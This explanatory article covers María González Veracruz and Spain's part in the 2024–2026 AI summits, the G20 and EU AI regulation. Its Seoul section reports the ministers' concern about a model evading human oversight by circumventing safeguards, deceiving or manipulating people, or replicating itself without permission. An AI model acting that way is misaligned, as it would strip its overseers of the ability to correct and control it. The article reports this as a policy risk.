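# María González Veracruz and Spain's part in international AI summits, 2024 to 2026

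## Her office, and what Spain signed in Seoul before she took the AI post

María González Veracruz (born 1979) is a Spanish Socialist politician who became Secretary of State for Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence on 24 September 2024. She ranks directly below the Minister for Digital Transformation and the Civil Service, Óscar López, and reports to him. Under Spanish law, a Secretary of State is directly responsible for carrying out government policy in one field, and the minister can delegate to that person the task of representing the ministry, including abroad. She can therefore speak for Spain at an international summit without a seat in the Council of Ministers, Spain's cabinet. The policy she defends there is the government's and not hers alone, which is a reason not to read too much into her speeches.

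According to esmartcity.es, a Spanish trade site, González Veracruz earned a degree in biochemistry at the University of Murcia, spent four years researching molecular genetics there and in Leipzig, and qualified as a secondary-school teacher of physics and chemistry. She sat in Murcia's regional assembly from 2007 to 2011 and in the national Congress from 2011 to 2019, where she was the Socialist group's spokesperson on technology and later on science and innovation. She was also part of the leadership of her party, the PSOE, between 2008 and 2016, and her portfolio always included science, innovation or technology.

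The dates of her government posts are in the official gazette, the Boletín Oficial del Estado (BOE). Under the BOE's *Real Decreto 832/2022, de 4 de octubre* (2022), she became Secretary of State for Telecommunications and Digital Infrastructures on 4 October 2022. She moved to the AI post under the BOE's *Real Decreto 984/2024, de 24 de septiembre* (2024), which López proposed and the Council of Ministers discussed that same day. Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation, in *María González Veracruz and Antonio Hernando, new Secretaries of State* (2024), announced the two halves of the reshuffle together: Hernando, until then a deputy director in the prime minister's office, took over telecommunications. (The English version of that release calls Hernando "she" at one point. Quotations from the ministry's translations need checking against the Spanish.)

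González Veracruz replaced Mayte Ledo in the AI post. Ledo had followed Carme Artigas, a leading negotiator of the EU AI Act, which sets duties according to risk. The job already involved international meetings. In February 2024, Ledo took part in a UNESCO forum on AI ethics in Slovenia, as Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation reported in *The Secretary of State for Digitalization and Artificial Intelligence participates* (2024).

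It is unclear whether González Veracruz still holds the post, because Spain held a general election on 29 November 2026 and she stood in it. She was Secretary of State on 23 October, when she spoke at the Murcia offices of the trade union UGT. According to UGT Región de Murcia's *María González Veracruz* (2026), she called AI's effect on employment a priority to tackle and regulate. A campaign notice, *María González Veracruz visitará Los Alcázares junto a los candidatos Caridad Rives* (2026), still gave her that title on 14 November. On 25 November, Reche's *María González Veracruz* (2026), published in elDiario.es, introduced her as the head of the Socialist list for Congress in Murcia.

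Her party then lost the general election. The conservative People's Party (PP) came first and has an absolute majority together with the far-right Vox, according to Europa Press' *El PP gana las elecciones y suma mayoría absoluta con Vox* (2026). By the next day, Pardo García's *Resultados de las elecciones generales del 29N, en directo* (2026) described Pedro Sánchez as acting prime minister. An outgoing Spanish government stays in place until its successor takes office, so in early December she is most likely still Secretary of State in a caretaker administration, though this is inferred from the dates. She has very probably also won a seat in Congress, because Reche's *El PSOE resiste como segunda fuerza en la Región de Murcia* (2026) put the Socialists second in Murcia, and second place in a ten-seat constituency is enough to elect the first name on the list. A PP-led government would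 almost certainly want its own person in the AI post.

### The summits and what their texts are worth in law

The AI summit series began at Bletchley Park, England, on 1 and 2 November 2023, when the British government brought together ministers, company executives and researchers to discuss frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Twenty-eight countries, including Spain, and the EU agreed a declaration there. Participants wanted another summit every six months, according to *The AI Seoul Summit*, a briefing by the Washington think tank CSIS. The later summits were less frequent than that, taking place in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026.

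South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted the Seoul meeting. Heads of government met by video on 21 May, and digital ministers met in person on 22 May. The hosts added innovation and inclusivity to an agenda that had been mostly about safety. CSIS saw some merit in the complaint that the broader agenda diluted what had made Bletchley distinctive. But it considered the spread of AI safety institutes, which are public bodies that test advanced models, a substantive result.

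The texts agreed at these summits are political statements and do not legally bind governments. After signing a treaty, most states need their parliaments to ratify it, and from a fixed date they owe each other its obligations. The summit texts are not ratified, have no date of entry into force, and nobody is responsible for checking compliance. A government that ignores one risks embarrassment at most.

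European bodies also approved two binding AI instruments that week. On 17 May 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted what Le Grand Continent (2024) called the first binding international treaty on AI. On 21 May, the day of the leaders' video session, the EU's member states gave final approval to the AI Act, which binds companies operating in Spain. The Act is a better starting point than the Seoul texts for finding out what Spain is legally obliged to do about AI.

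The word "signed" is a little strong. The UK government used the phrase "agreed by countries" on its page for the ministers' text, the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for advancing AI safety, innovation and inclusivity* (2024), but listed "signatories" in its press release the same day, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Both words are in common use, and the difference hardly matters for a text with no legal force.

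### Two Seoul texts, one with Spain's name on it

Reports on the Seoul summit often treat its documents as one, which leads to a mistake about Spain. Australia's Department of Industry reprints both documents in full in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

Ten countries (the G7 members, Australia, South Korea and Singapore) and the EU agreed to the Seoul Declaration, the leaders' text of 21 May. Spain was covered only through the EU, while France, Germany and Italy also joined as countries. The leaders described safety, innovation and inclusivity as goals that depend on one another, and backed the creation of safety institutes and supervisory bodies. In an annex, the Seoul Statement of Intent, the same eleven parties said they aimed to link such bodies in an international network. Spain's way into that network was therefore through the EU, which had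 suggested that the European Commission's AI Office would do the work of a safety institute.

A day later, Spain signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement in its own name, along with 26 other countries and the EU. This wider group included India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Mexico and Saudi Arabia. China sent representatives to the ministers' discussions but is not listed as a signatory.

Spain joined the statement and is also on the official list of summit participants, the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Countries could join without attending: the list has 20 governments and omits eight of the statement's 27 countries, including the Netherlands and New Zealand.

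### What the ministers undertook

The safety part of the Ministerial Statement starts with external evaluations of frontier models, in which someone other than the developer tests a model for dangerous abilities. In paragraph 1.2 the ministers recognised an "increasing role in promoting credible external evaluations" of models that come from developers in their own countries and could pose severe risks.

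That left little for Spain to evaluate, because no Spanish developer was building frontier models. The government's own project was ALIA, a family of language models. In May 2024 the then minister, José Luis Escrivá, told an audience in the United States that ALIA would train on a larger share of Spanish and Spain's co-official languages than existing models did, according to the Ministry for Digital Transformation's *Escrivá advocates for a transparent and open AI* (2024). ALIA was about language coverage and public service, and was very different from the systems the ministers had in mind in paragraph 1.2. Spain had more of a stake in paragraph 1.6, where the ministers accepted that methods for testing AI should take account of different languages and cultures.

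The ministers gave two examples of what "severe" means. One, in paragraph 1.3, is a model that could meaningfully help non-state actors develop, make, obtain or use chemical or biological weapons, a danger that depends on a human wanting to do harm.

In paragraph 1.4, the ministers recognised that severe risks could come from a model able or inclined "to evade human oversight". It might do so by getting around its safeguards, by manipulating and deceiving people, or by replicating and adapting on its own without explicit human permission. A model replicates when it copies itself to other machines and keeps running there. The ministers referred to a model's "capability or propensity". A capability is something a model can do when someone asks for it or sets it up, while a propensity is something it tends to do anyway, so a test for capability can miss a propensity.

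The ministers also called for more data on models with advanced agentic capabilities, which carry out long tasks by themselves. They acknowledged the need to prevent both misuse and misalignment, where a system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Spain thus agreed in May 2024 that an AI system might one day deceive its overseers or escape their control, and that governments should treat this as a severe risk. Many people still regarded that possibility as science fiction. The ministers wrote that such risks "could be posed", and did not claim that any existing model posed them.

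Paragraph W3, in the closing part headed "Way forward", comes closest to a promise with a deadline. It concerns thresholds, which are levels of risk or defined capabilities at which a model counts as severely dangerous if nobody applies safeguards to it. For instance, a threshold might be the ability to take a person with basic laboratory training through the production of a nerve agent. Because the measurement deliberately excludes safeguards, a model could reach a threshold and still be fit for release once its developer had put adequate protections in place.

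The ministers planned to identify such thresholds with companies, researchers and civil society, and to define the capabilities that would trigger them. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris, but missed that target.

The British press release made this sound firmer than it was. It announced that countries had agreed "for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds", but in the text itself the ministers only "plan to collaborate", with "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration". No minister undertook to adopt a threshold or to take action on a model that crossed one. Michelle Donelan, then the UK technology secretary, said that day that companies would set levels of risk beyond which they would not release a model, and countries would work out where risks become severe. The companies' part was set out in a separate document, the Frontier AI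 Safety Commitments, which 16 AI firms had signed the day before.

In paragraph 2.1, on innovation, the ministers recognised the value of governance that helps an AI industry to grow. They added that governments should not only fund investment, research and training but also consider legal and institutional frameworks, including protection for personal data, copyright and other intellectual property. The paragraph presents these frameworks as something an AI industry needs, rather than as restrictions imposed on it for safety. A Spanish government that had just helped to pass the AI Act could comfortably sign that. So could governments that had no intention of passing anything similar, because the ministers agreed only that such frameworks should be considered.

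Diplomats choose their verbs with care, and the ministers used firmer ones for promoting AI than for safety. In the safety paragraphs they "recognize", "acknowledge", "note", "plan" and "aim". They use "committed" only further down, for giving small firms and universities access to AI resources (2.3), for AI education (3.2) and for supporting advances in the technology (3.3). The British press release also blurs this difference by saying that countries had "committed to working with companies" on safeguards against models that evade oversight. In paragraph 1.4 the ministers only acknowledged the necessity of doing so.

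### Who spoke for Spain

There is no record of who represented Spain in Seoul. The official list of participants includes governments but not their delegates. Escrivá headed the ministry at the time and Ledo held the AI post, so either is a reasonable guess, but an official or a diplomat could equally have attended instead.

González Veracruz was then in the same ministry, running telecommunications and digital infrastructure. She took over AI policy four months after the summit, and there is no evidence that she was involved in Spain's signing of the Ministerial Statement.

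## The Paris summit of February 2025

The AI Action Summit took place in the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, less than five months after González Veracruz took over AI policy. France and India co-chaired it. Governments, companies, researchers and campaigners met in a large forum on the first day, and heads of state and government held a plenary session on the second. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) lists five themes: public service AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety, which had been the purpose of the Bletchley Park meeting, was now part of the trust theme.

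### Who went for Spain

Héctor Gómez, Spain's ambassador to the United Nations, is the only Spanish official on record at the Paris summit. Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reports in *Ambassador Héctor Gómez participates in the Artificial Intelligence Summit in Paris* (2025) that he attended both days with his Costa Rican counterpart, Maritza Chan, and took part in a workshop on global governance. He had UN business there because he and Chan were leading the talks on the UN's planned Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue on AI. From Paris they went to Geneva for briefings with national delegates and UN agencies.

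It is therefore unclear whether Gómez also represented the Spanish government in the leaders' plenary. No known record places González Veracruz, López or Sánchez in Paris on those days. That is only weak evidence that they stayed away, since a minister's attendance may get only a few paragraphs in the national press, and a Secretary of State's may get even less. No remarks by González Veracruz at the summit are known either, so any account of her defending Spain's position there would be guesswork.

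Governments had settled almost all of the text before the summit, so attendance mattered less than might be expected. The draft in the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which went to member states on 7 February, is nearly identical to the final version, though it still gave the number of participating countries as "XX". One of the few substantive changes was to the paragraph on governance, which had governments working towards "a mapping of existing areas of AI governance" in the draft but only taking note of discussions elsewhere in the final version.

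Spain had already voted on the Statement by then. The EU's member states had to approve the European Commission's endorsement of it on the Union's behalf, and they did so in writing. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that every delegation had voted in favour by the evening of 6 February, four days before the summit. This is the clearest evidence of a Spanish decision on the text. González Veracruz's ministry was probably involved in the vote, since the Council handled the matter as telecommunications business, but no known document links her to it personally.

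### What the Paris Statement covers

The Paris Statement has six short paragraphs, and the Council's papers classify it as a non-binding instrument, so it has no more legal force than the Seoul texts. The signatories affirmed six priorities:

- wider access to AI, to reduce digital divides
- AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy"
- conditions in which innovation can thrive without market concentration
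- uses of AI that are good for work and labour markets
- AI that is sustainable for people and the planet
- stronger international cooperation on governance

The text lists six priorities, one of which includes "safe" among seven adjectives. This roughly reflects how little emphasis the text as a whole puts on safety.

The signatories also welcomed an observatory at the International Energy Agency (IEA) to track AI's energy use, and recognised a need for a network of observatories on AI and jobs. The IEA's director, Fatih Birol, said in Paris that its observatory would open on 10 April, according to Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations*. The signatories reaffirmed their commitment to starting the UN's Global Dialogue and Scientific Panel, the part of the text closest to Gómez's work.

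A footnote limits the Statement to civil applications and uses of AI, so it covers a model used to read hospital scans but not the same model used to sort drone footage for an army. The footnote appears in the official French text but not in the English text published by the Prime Minister of Canada.

### Who signed, and which side texts Spain joined

That French text, the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive pour la population* (2025), is on the French presidency's letterhead and is dated 11 February. It lists 60 signatories: 58 countries, including Spain, plus the EU and the African Union Commission.

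Press counts of the signatories vary. The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025) matches the official list, but AL24 News' *61 Countries Sign Declaration on AI at Paris Summit* (2025) gives 61 countries, citing the Élysée. Climate Action also counted 61 countries, plus the two unions. The most likely explanation is that a few governments joined late, since the Deccan Chronicle's *AI Paris Summit launches platform to address digital divides* wrote of 60 signatories "so far". The longest list, in Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), has 73 entries because it adds organisations such as UNESCO and the AI company Hugging Face. It also includes Estonia twice and leaves out Cambodia. Spain is on both the official list and Digital Watch's.

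All 27 EU members signed as individual countries, so Spain's signature reveals little about Spanish policy in particular. The bigger change since Seoul was among the large powers. China had not joined the Seoul Ministerial Statement but signed the Paris text, while the United States and the United Kingdom had agreed to the Seoul statement but declined to sign in Paris.

Several side initiatives came out of the same summit, and Spain's part in them is harder to establish:

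- **Public-interest AI.** Nine countries founded a platform and incubator to support shared data, open tools and training: Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia. Spain was not a founder.
- **Sustainable AI.** France and the UN Environment Programme announced a coalition on AI's environmental effects, with leading technology companies among its members. It is unclear whether Spain joined.
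- **AI weapons.** A separate declaration dealt with keeping weapons that use AI under human control, a subject outside the main Statement's civil remit. Spain's signature on it is unconfirmed.

Little can be concluded from Spain's absence from the first group. Italy did not join either, and formally reserved its decision because there were "not enough details" about the platform. Other governments may well have had the same concern without putting it in writing.

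### What became of severe risk

The Seoul ministers had covered weapons, loss of human oversight and external evaluations, and had planned to bring proposals for risk thresholds to Paris.

The Paris Statement contains no thresholds, no new date for them and no explanation of what happened to the plan. The words "frontier" and "severe" do not appear in it. In paragraph 5, the only one mainly about safety, the signatories commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". The one risk they name is to "information integrity", which covers deepfakes and other false content. They also promise to continue work on transparency.

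Two smaller items that Spain had endorsed in Seoul, linguistic diversity and intellectual property, survived in the Paris statement on a list of subjects for "global reflection". Linguistic diversity matters to Spain because of ALIA, but inclusion on such a list carries little weight.

The footnote on civil use does not explain the omissions, because the severe risks in the Seoul text can come from civil products, such as a commercial chatbot. In a memo before the summit, the French Foreign Ministry had listed "the most extreme risks" under the heading of trust, alongside visible abuses such as a deepfake fraud that cost a Hong Kong company 26 million dollars. But the draft that the Council circulated on 7 February did not mention the extreme risks.

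Technically, no government broke a promise, and no signatory withdrew from the Seoul text, so Spain's formal position on severe risk did not change. But political declarations depend on governments repeating them. When a declaration leaves out a plan that ministers had been preparing for it, companies can reasonably conclude that governments are no longer in a hurry.

### The dispute over the agenda

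CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* described a shift at the summit from safety to "action", which it took to mean AI adoption. Torchio (2025) asked in the subtitle of *The Paris Summit*, a commentary for the European Policy Centre in Brussels, whether this was goodbye to global AI safety. Coste (2025), in *AI Action Summit*, quoted the opening of a TIME report by Billy Perrigo, who summed up the week's message as "Safety concerns are out, optimism is in".

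The organisers thought the older agenda was too narrow. Anne Bouverot, President Emmanuel Macron's special envoy, wrote in the Élysée's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* that people consulted around the world did not want to be "passive consumers" of AI and wanted a say in its design. The organisers objected to a market concentrated in a few private firms and cited forecasts that AI's energy needs would be ten times higher in 2026 than in 2023. Bouverot wanted to move the conversation "from science fiction to reality". According to El Diario de Atacama's *Cumbre de IA en Francia* (2025), she said in her opening speech that many countries feared being left behind and being unable to launch their own AI solutions.

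India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, said that an AI system asked for a picture of someone writing with their left hand will tend to show them using their right, because right-handed writing dominates its training data. He used the example to argue for unbiased data and for development in poorer countries, according to USISPF's *Paris AI Action Summit* (2025), a summary by a US-India business forum.

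Most of the governments in Paris had no frontier developer to evaluate, so an agenda of thresholds and model testing gave them little to do. Spain was one of them, and access, languages and jobs were closer to its ministry's work. France also had commercial reasons to prefer optimism. Much of the press kit promotes French start-ups, nuclear electricity and fast planning permission for data centres to investors. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen used the summit to announce a €200 billion AI initiative, according to Agence Europe's *AI summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress*.

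But the organisers' reasons for adding subjects don't justify dropping one. The ministers in Seoul had covered innovation, inclusivity and severe risk in the same document. A paragraph on thresholds would not have detracted from the energy observatory.

Damini Satija, Amnesty International's technology director, made a different complaint on the opening day. In *AI Action Summit must meaningfully center binding and enforceable regulation* (2025), Satija called civil society's participation in the main agenda "wholly inadequate" and criticised the lack of help with visas. Satija wanted binding rules against harms already happening, such as facial recognition for mass surveillance and risk scores in welfare systems. Voluntary thresholds for frontier models would not have met that demand, even if the governments had delivered them on time.

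### Why the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign

A British government spokesperson told The Guardian that the Statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security, as HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* reported. The spokesperson added that the UK agreed with much of the text and had signed agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity in Paris. Prime Minister Keir Starmer's spokesperson told Reuters that Britain would only sign up to initiatives in its national interest. The objection about security fits with what Britain, which had hosted the Bletchley summit and co-hosted the Seoul one, had asked for before, but a wish to stay close to Washington may also have played a part.

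The United States did not immediately give a reason. Vice-President JD Vance's speech is the best available guide to its thinking. He told the summit he had not come to talk about AI safety: "I'm here to talk about AI opportunities" (Table.Media, *AI Action Summit*, 2025). He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. That does not fully explain why the United States refused the Statement, which regulates nothing. The administration may have disliked the commitment to UN processes or the language of inclusion and sustainability, but this is speculation.

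Vance's speech probably mattered more to Spain than the missing signature. Spain had helped negotiate the AI Act and had to enforce it, and Vance was also telling Europeans to dismantle their regulations, according to the New York Times report that Coste excerpts. Macron answered in his own summit speech, published on the French government's site Vie publique, that Europe would move faster while continuing to defend copyright, human creativity and children.

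López made much the same argument in Madrid on 26 February, presenting Spain as proof that digital regulation and competitiveness are compatible, according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *España es un ejemplo de que regulación digital y competitividad son compatibles* (2025). Nothing indicates that he was replying to Vance, but his remarks are the closest thing on record to a response from González Veracruz's ministry that month.

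## What she told the G20 in Cape Town about regulation and innovation

González Veracruz gave her fullest known statement abroad of her position in a speech in Cape Town on 30 September 2025. South Africa, which held the presidency of the G20 group of large economies, was hosting its first ministerial meeting on AI, data governance and innovation for sustainable development. Ministers and secretaries of state from 35 countries heard her, according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *España defiende en el G20 Sudáfrica el fortalecimiento del multilateralismo* (2025).

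Spain attends the G20 as a permanent guest rather than a member, by a custom that successive presidencies have followed since 2008. A guest can take part in the discussions, but G20 texts are agreements among the members, and Spain never holds the presidency. The EU is a full member, so Spain also has an indirect voice, much as it had in the Seoul Declaration. The release does not mention Spain signing anything in Cape Town.

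Her press office wrote that release, which is a summary with quotations. The English version, *Spain defends at G20 South Africa the strengthening of multilateralism* (2025), breaks off partway through her list of examples, so the Spanish text is the better source.

### Trust as the link between rules and growth

González Veracruz told the meeting that Spain wanted to develop AI's potential and use it to promote "innovation, competitiveness and social cohesion". Spain also wanted to limit AI's risks and safeguard people's digital rights. These aims can easily conflict, since most safeguards require time or money. She connected them by arguing that governments have to protect personal data and intellectual property if they want businesses and citizens to trust AI.

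The argument in the release can be extended slightly to cover demand. A hospital that doesn't know where its patients' records will end up is unlikely to buy a diagnostic system, and a publisher that fears losing control of its catalogue is unlikely to license it to an AI developer. Rules that settle such questions in advance could bring in customers and data, and the wider use could offset some of the cost of regulation. Medicines and air travel are familiar precedents. But the argument depends on how much trust a particular rule creates and how much the rule costs, and the release contains no evidence from her on either.

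Intellectual property is the difficult part, because developers train language models on enormous amounts of text, much of it under copyright, and stronger protection raises the price of that text or makes it unavailable. This is a particular problem for anyone building a model in a smaller language, as Spain was, because there is less text to begin with.

She also wanted experts, companies and citizens to take part in the global governance of AI alongside states. She said Spain wanted to support local AI ecosystems and public infrastructure so that AI could contribute to development aid. At AI for Africa, a separate summit in Cape Town, she said that AI cannot grow in places without connectivity and that the EU should mobilise resources to close that gap.

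### What her examples support

Most of her examples were public investments:

- Spain's AI strategy, worth €1.5 billion
- the public language model ALIA, along with a community meant to turn it into practical tools for small firms
- the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, which the EU had chosen as one of seven "AI factories" (supercomputing centres that also serve companies and researchers) and which she said could become a much larger "gigafactory"
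- the Spanish Society for Technological Transformation (SETT), a state investment company with €16 billion for fields such as microchips, sustainable AI and quantum technology

The English release omits the gigafactory and SETT, and therefore the largest sum in the speech.

On regulation, she cited Spain's Charter of Digital Rights and its observatory, and Spain's work on the EU AI Act. She also cited the UN resolution Spain had helped negotiate and the planned Valencia laboratory.

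These examples show that a government can regulate AI and subsidise it at the same time, but not that regulation helps innovation, or even that it does no harm. A critic could accept every example and reply that Spain was spending public money to make up for the effect of its own rules. To answer that, González Veracruz would have needed evidence about companies, such as how many adopted AI because the rules reassured them, or how much compliance cost them. Three small Spanish firms had come to Cape Town for a G20 innovation contest, among them Quibim, a Valencia company that uses AI to analyse medical images. Quibim would have been a good test case because it works in a heavily regulated field, but the release only describes its business.

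### Language and sovereignty in Andorra

On 28 October, she spoke in Andorra at a meeting on digital cooperation between Spain and Latin America. "Technological sovereignty cannot be understood without linguistic sovereignty", she said, according to the ministry's *María González Veracruz defiende en Andorra “una posición unida de Europa”* (2025). She wanted Spanish, Portuguese and the region's other languages to have an active presence in AI.

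A model learns from the text its developers give it, and English dominates the text available online. A country that depends on foreign models for schools or public offices also depends on foreign companies to decide which languages to support well. She presented ALIA as a step towards "shared technological sovereignty" that would let the Ibero-American world deal with English-language models on equal terms.

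"Equal terms" is an ambitious goal for ALIA. A model can cover a language well and still be less capable than its commercial rivals, which already handle Spanish competently because so many of their customers speak it. The case for ALIA is stronger in Basque or Galician, which are much smaller markets. It is less clear what a model that prioritises Spain's own languages offers Brazil.

She also called in Andorra for "regulatory convergence" and shared regulatory spaces between the two regions. This went further than her Cape Town speech, in which she presented European regulation as an achievement but, as far as the release shows, did not ask anyone to copy it. Spain had an institutional reason to raise the subject, since it was then running the temporary secretariat of the Ibero-American Conference. *II Foro Digital Andorra Informe* (2026), later published by the Conference's permanent secretariat,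 SEGIB, quotes her description of AI as a "historic opportunity" to redefine international cooperation.

### Her line and the government's

González Veracruz's message changed little over the following year. In June 2026 she spoke at the annual summit of DigitalES, a Spanish technology industry association. According to Muñoz-Gallego (2026), in *González Veracruz impulsa la IA como clave para derechos y competitividad*, she argued that AI should extend rights, strengthen competitiveness and make the digital transformation more human. In October she spoke about technology and working conditions at the trade union UGT in Murcia. According to UGT, she said the new technology must come with social progress, and cited a planned centre for designing secure chips as a source of good jobs in the region. With an election five weeks away, she also accused the right of offering a "chainsaw" model of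 cuts to rights.

So she changed her emphasis to suit her audience but kept the same position, which is hard to distinguish from that of her minister, Óscar López. At a conference in Italy in December 2025, López answered calls for Europe to deregulate by defending a European model, distinct from the American and Chinese ones, that could be "competitive with regulation", according to the Spanish prime minister's office in *Óscar López urges Europe to lead its own AI model* (2025). In May 2026 he proposed an alliance of middle powers to build a technological "third way", according to a ministry release from that month. By September he was telling people not to fear innovation, according to El Plural's *Óscar López pone límites a la IA pero pide no tenerle miedo* (2026).

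A week after that, Sánchez called for strict regulation of AI and a "great national agreement" on it, according to Diario de León's *Sánchez apuesta por una regulación estricta de la IA* (2026). González Veracruz is not on record as using a word as strong as "strict" abroad. López also tended to be more specific than she was about threats. In Italy he talked about disinformation, anonymous social media accounts and the personal liability of platform directors, whereas she focused more on languages, investment and development. The difference probably reflects a division of labour more than a disagreement.

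### Who can take credit for the AI Act

In Cape Town she said that Spain had driven the EU's AI regulation forward during its presidency of the Council of the EU, and called the result the first international regulatory standard in the field. Spain held the six-month rotating presidency in the second half of 2023. The country holding it chairs most ministerial meetings and negotiates with the European Parliament on behalf of the member states.

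Negotiators reached a political agreement on the EU's AI Act in December 2023, during Spain's presidency of the Council. Carme Artigas, who then held Spain's AI post, led the talks for the Council, while González Veracruz was still in telecommunications. González Veracruz could fairly cite the deal as her government's achievement, though not as her own. Spain also shared the credit with the European Commission, which wrote the original proposal in 2021, and with the other presidencies that handled the file before and after.

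"First international standard" is roughly right. The Council of Europe's treaty was adopted a few days before the Act's final approval, but the Act was in force by August 2024, before any country had signed the treaty.

Spain's claim to leadership is strongest on institutions. It approved the statute of AESIA, its AI supervisory agency, in August 2023. La Moncloa's *Buen uso y gobernanza de la IA* (2026), a set of government slides, calls Spain the first European country to have such an agency. In November 2023, while the EU AI Act was still a proposal, Spain also set up a regulatory sandbox, where a supervisor helps companies try out compliance.

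### Spain's own AI law

Spain has done much worse at passing the law its agency needs. The AI Act applies directly in every member state, but each government must name its own supervisors and set its own penalties. The deadline for naming supervisors was August 2025. The Spanish cabinet approved a draft law in March 2025 and promised to handle it urgently, according to the ministry's announcement at the time. It did not send a bill to Congress until 26 May 2026.

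The ministry's *El Gobierno aprueba el proyecto de ley que garantizará una supervisión humana* (2026) and the Congreso de los Diputados' *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (2026) set out the content of the bill. AESIA would be the default supervisor for areas such as hiring and education. The data protection agency would supervise biometrics and border control, the judiciary's governing council would supervise AI in the courts, and existing regulators would keep overseeing products like toys, vehicles and medical devices. Maximum fines would range from €500,000 or 0.5% of turnover for the mildest offences to €35 million or 7% for the worst, with allowances for small firms and for companies that fix the problem.

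González Veracruz's department would also gain powers. Its Directorate-General for AI would approve and monitor the bodies that certify many high-risk systems. When a use was newly banned or classed as high-risk, her office would propose which authority should supervise it, and the cabinet would decide.

The bill was with Congress's economy committee, and members had until 30 June to table amendments. Sánchez then called an early election. Almost all pending legislation lapses when a Spanish parliament dissolves, and Civio's *Estas son las leyes en tramitación que caen* (2026) counted more than 300 initiatives lost this way. The 14 surviving initiatives listed in El Plural's *La herencia recibida del 29-N* (2026) are reforms of regional statutes, proposals from regional parliaments and citizens' initiatives. The AI bill is a government bill and so is none of these, which means it has almost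 certainly lapsed. EU law will still require the next government to pass something like it.

Accounts differ on whether AESIA can issue fines in the meantime. El Plural's *España tiene un inspector de la IA con poder para multar* (2026) reported in September that the agency had held full power to impose fines of up to €35 million since August 2025, when the Act's chapter on penalties began to apply. But the ministry had explained in May that, under Spanish administrative law, an authority can only punish if a statute defines the offences, the penalties and the procedure. Supplying that statute was one of the bill's main purposes. The ministry's account is more convincing, which means that AESIA probably still cannot issue a fine under the Act, three years after Spain was first to set up an AI supervisor.

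### Changing the Act while applying it

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to simplify the EU's digital rules, including a delay to the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems. The duties covering uses such as recruitment were due to apply from August 2026, but the Commission wanted to be able to postpone them to as late as December 2027.

López backed the simplification proposal in December 2025, saying that "simplification is not deregulation". His reported remarks did not mention the dates. The EU reached a deal on changes to the Act on 7 May 2026. The ministry's account of the deal focuses on two new bans, one on AI systems that generate sexual deepfakes of people without their consent and the other on AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The ministry credits the initiative to Spain, with French support, and links it to the scandal over nude images of women and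 minors produced by Grok, the assistant on the social network X. The bans raise the number of prohibited practices from eight to ten.

Spain thus publicised the part of the reform that made the Act stricter and kept quiet about the part that delayed its obligations. Supporting both is reasonably consistent, because a ban on sexual deepfakes places no burden on ordinary companies, while the high-risk duties require documentation, testing and human oversight for products that many firms sell. But a delay is hard to reconcile with the claim that regulation and innovation never conflict.

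### Does regulation slow European firms?

The argument that regulation holds back innovation rests mainly on fixed costs. A company has to document a high-risk system and check its compliance whether it has ten customers or ten million, so the burden falls hardest on start-ups. Uncertainty adds to the burden, because a firm that does not know when a rule will apply, or which authority will enforce it, may launch elsewhere first. Spain's unfinished law is a small example of this uncertainty. JD Vance had made the political version of the argument in Paris, and Spanish industry makes a milder one. In DigitalES's *Public policies and investment at the Digital Summit Latam* (2026), the group's head called for regulatory and tax reforms to make digital investment viable, though he was discussing infrastructure, not the AI Act.

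González Veracruz replied with the argument from trust. López went further when he presented the bill in May, calling Spain "the best example" that regulation and innovation do not compete. As evidence, the government's slides list a Stanford University ranking that puts Spain seventh in the world for progress in AI, two EU AI factories, and companies such as Multiverse Computing, which compresses large models so that they use less energy.

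This evidence is thin. A national ranking reflects universities, investment and the size of the economy as well as regulation. Most of the Act's duties on high-risk systems had not started to apply when the government cited the ranking, so Spain could hardly have shown by then that companies thrive under them. The same slides promote the sandbox as a way to reach the market faster and eliminate "regulatory risks", which suggests that the rules can delay companies and expose them to risk.

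The critics have a similar difficulty, because rules that have barely taken effect cannot explain much of Europe's existing lag in AI. Limited access to capital and computing power seems a more likely cause, and much of what González Veracruz listed in Cape Town aimed to provide both. The most defensible version of her position is that regulation does burden companies but is worth it, and that public support can ease the burden on small firms. The bill, with its sandbox and reduced fines, was based on roughly that assumption, though the speeches were more optimistic.

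### The risks missing from the record

According to the release on Cape Town, she called for AI's risks to be mitigated, but the only specific concerns it mentions are digital rights, personal data, intellectual property and unequal access. It omits the severe risks that Spain had recognised in Seoul sixteen months earlier, such as models that help with weapons or evade human oversight.

She may have raised them in a passage that her press office left out, but the meeting was about sustainable development, which gave her little reason to. A Spanish official might also avoid the topic for legal reasons. The AI Act reserves the supervision of general-purpose models, the kind that worried the Seoul ministers, to the Commission, and Spain's bill explicitly excludes them.

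Still, the same gap appears in the bill. Its preamble surveys international work on AI and mentions the Bletchley Declaration but not the Seoul statement. The government's presentation of the bill emphasizes human oversight, but its slides give the example of a system that drafts court judgments without a judge reviewing the reasoning. The ministers in Seoul had a different concern, which was that a model could get around the people checking it.

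## Spain at the United Nations and in New Delhi

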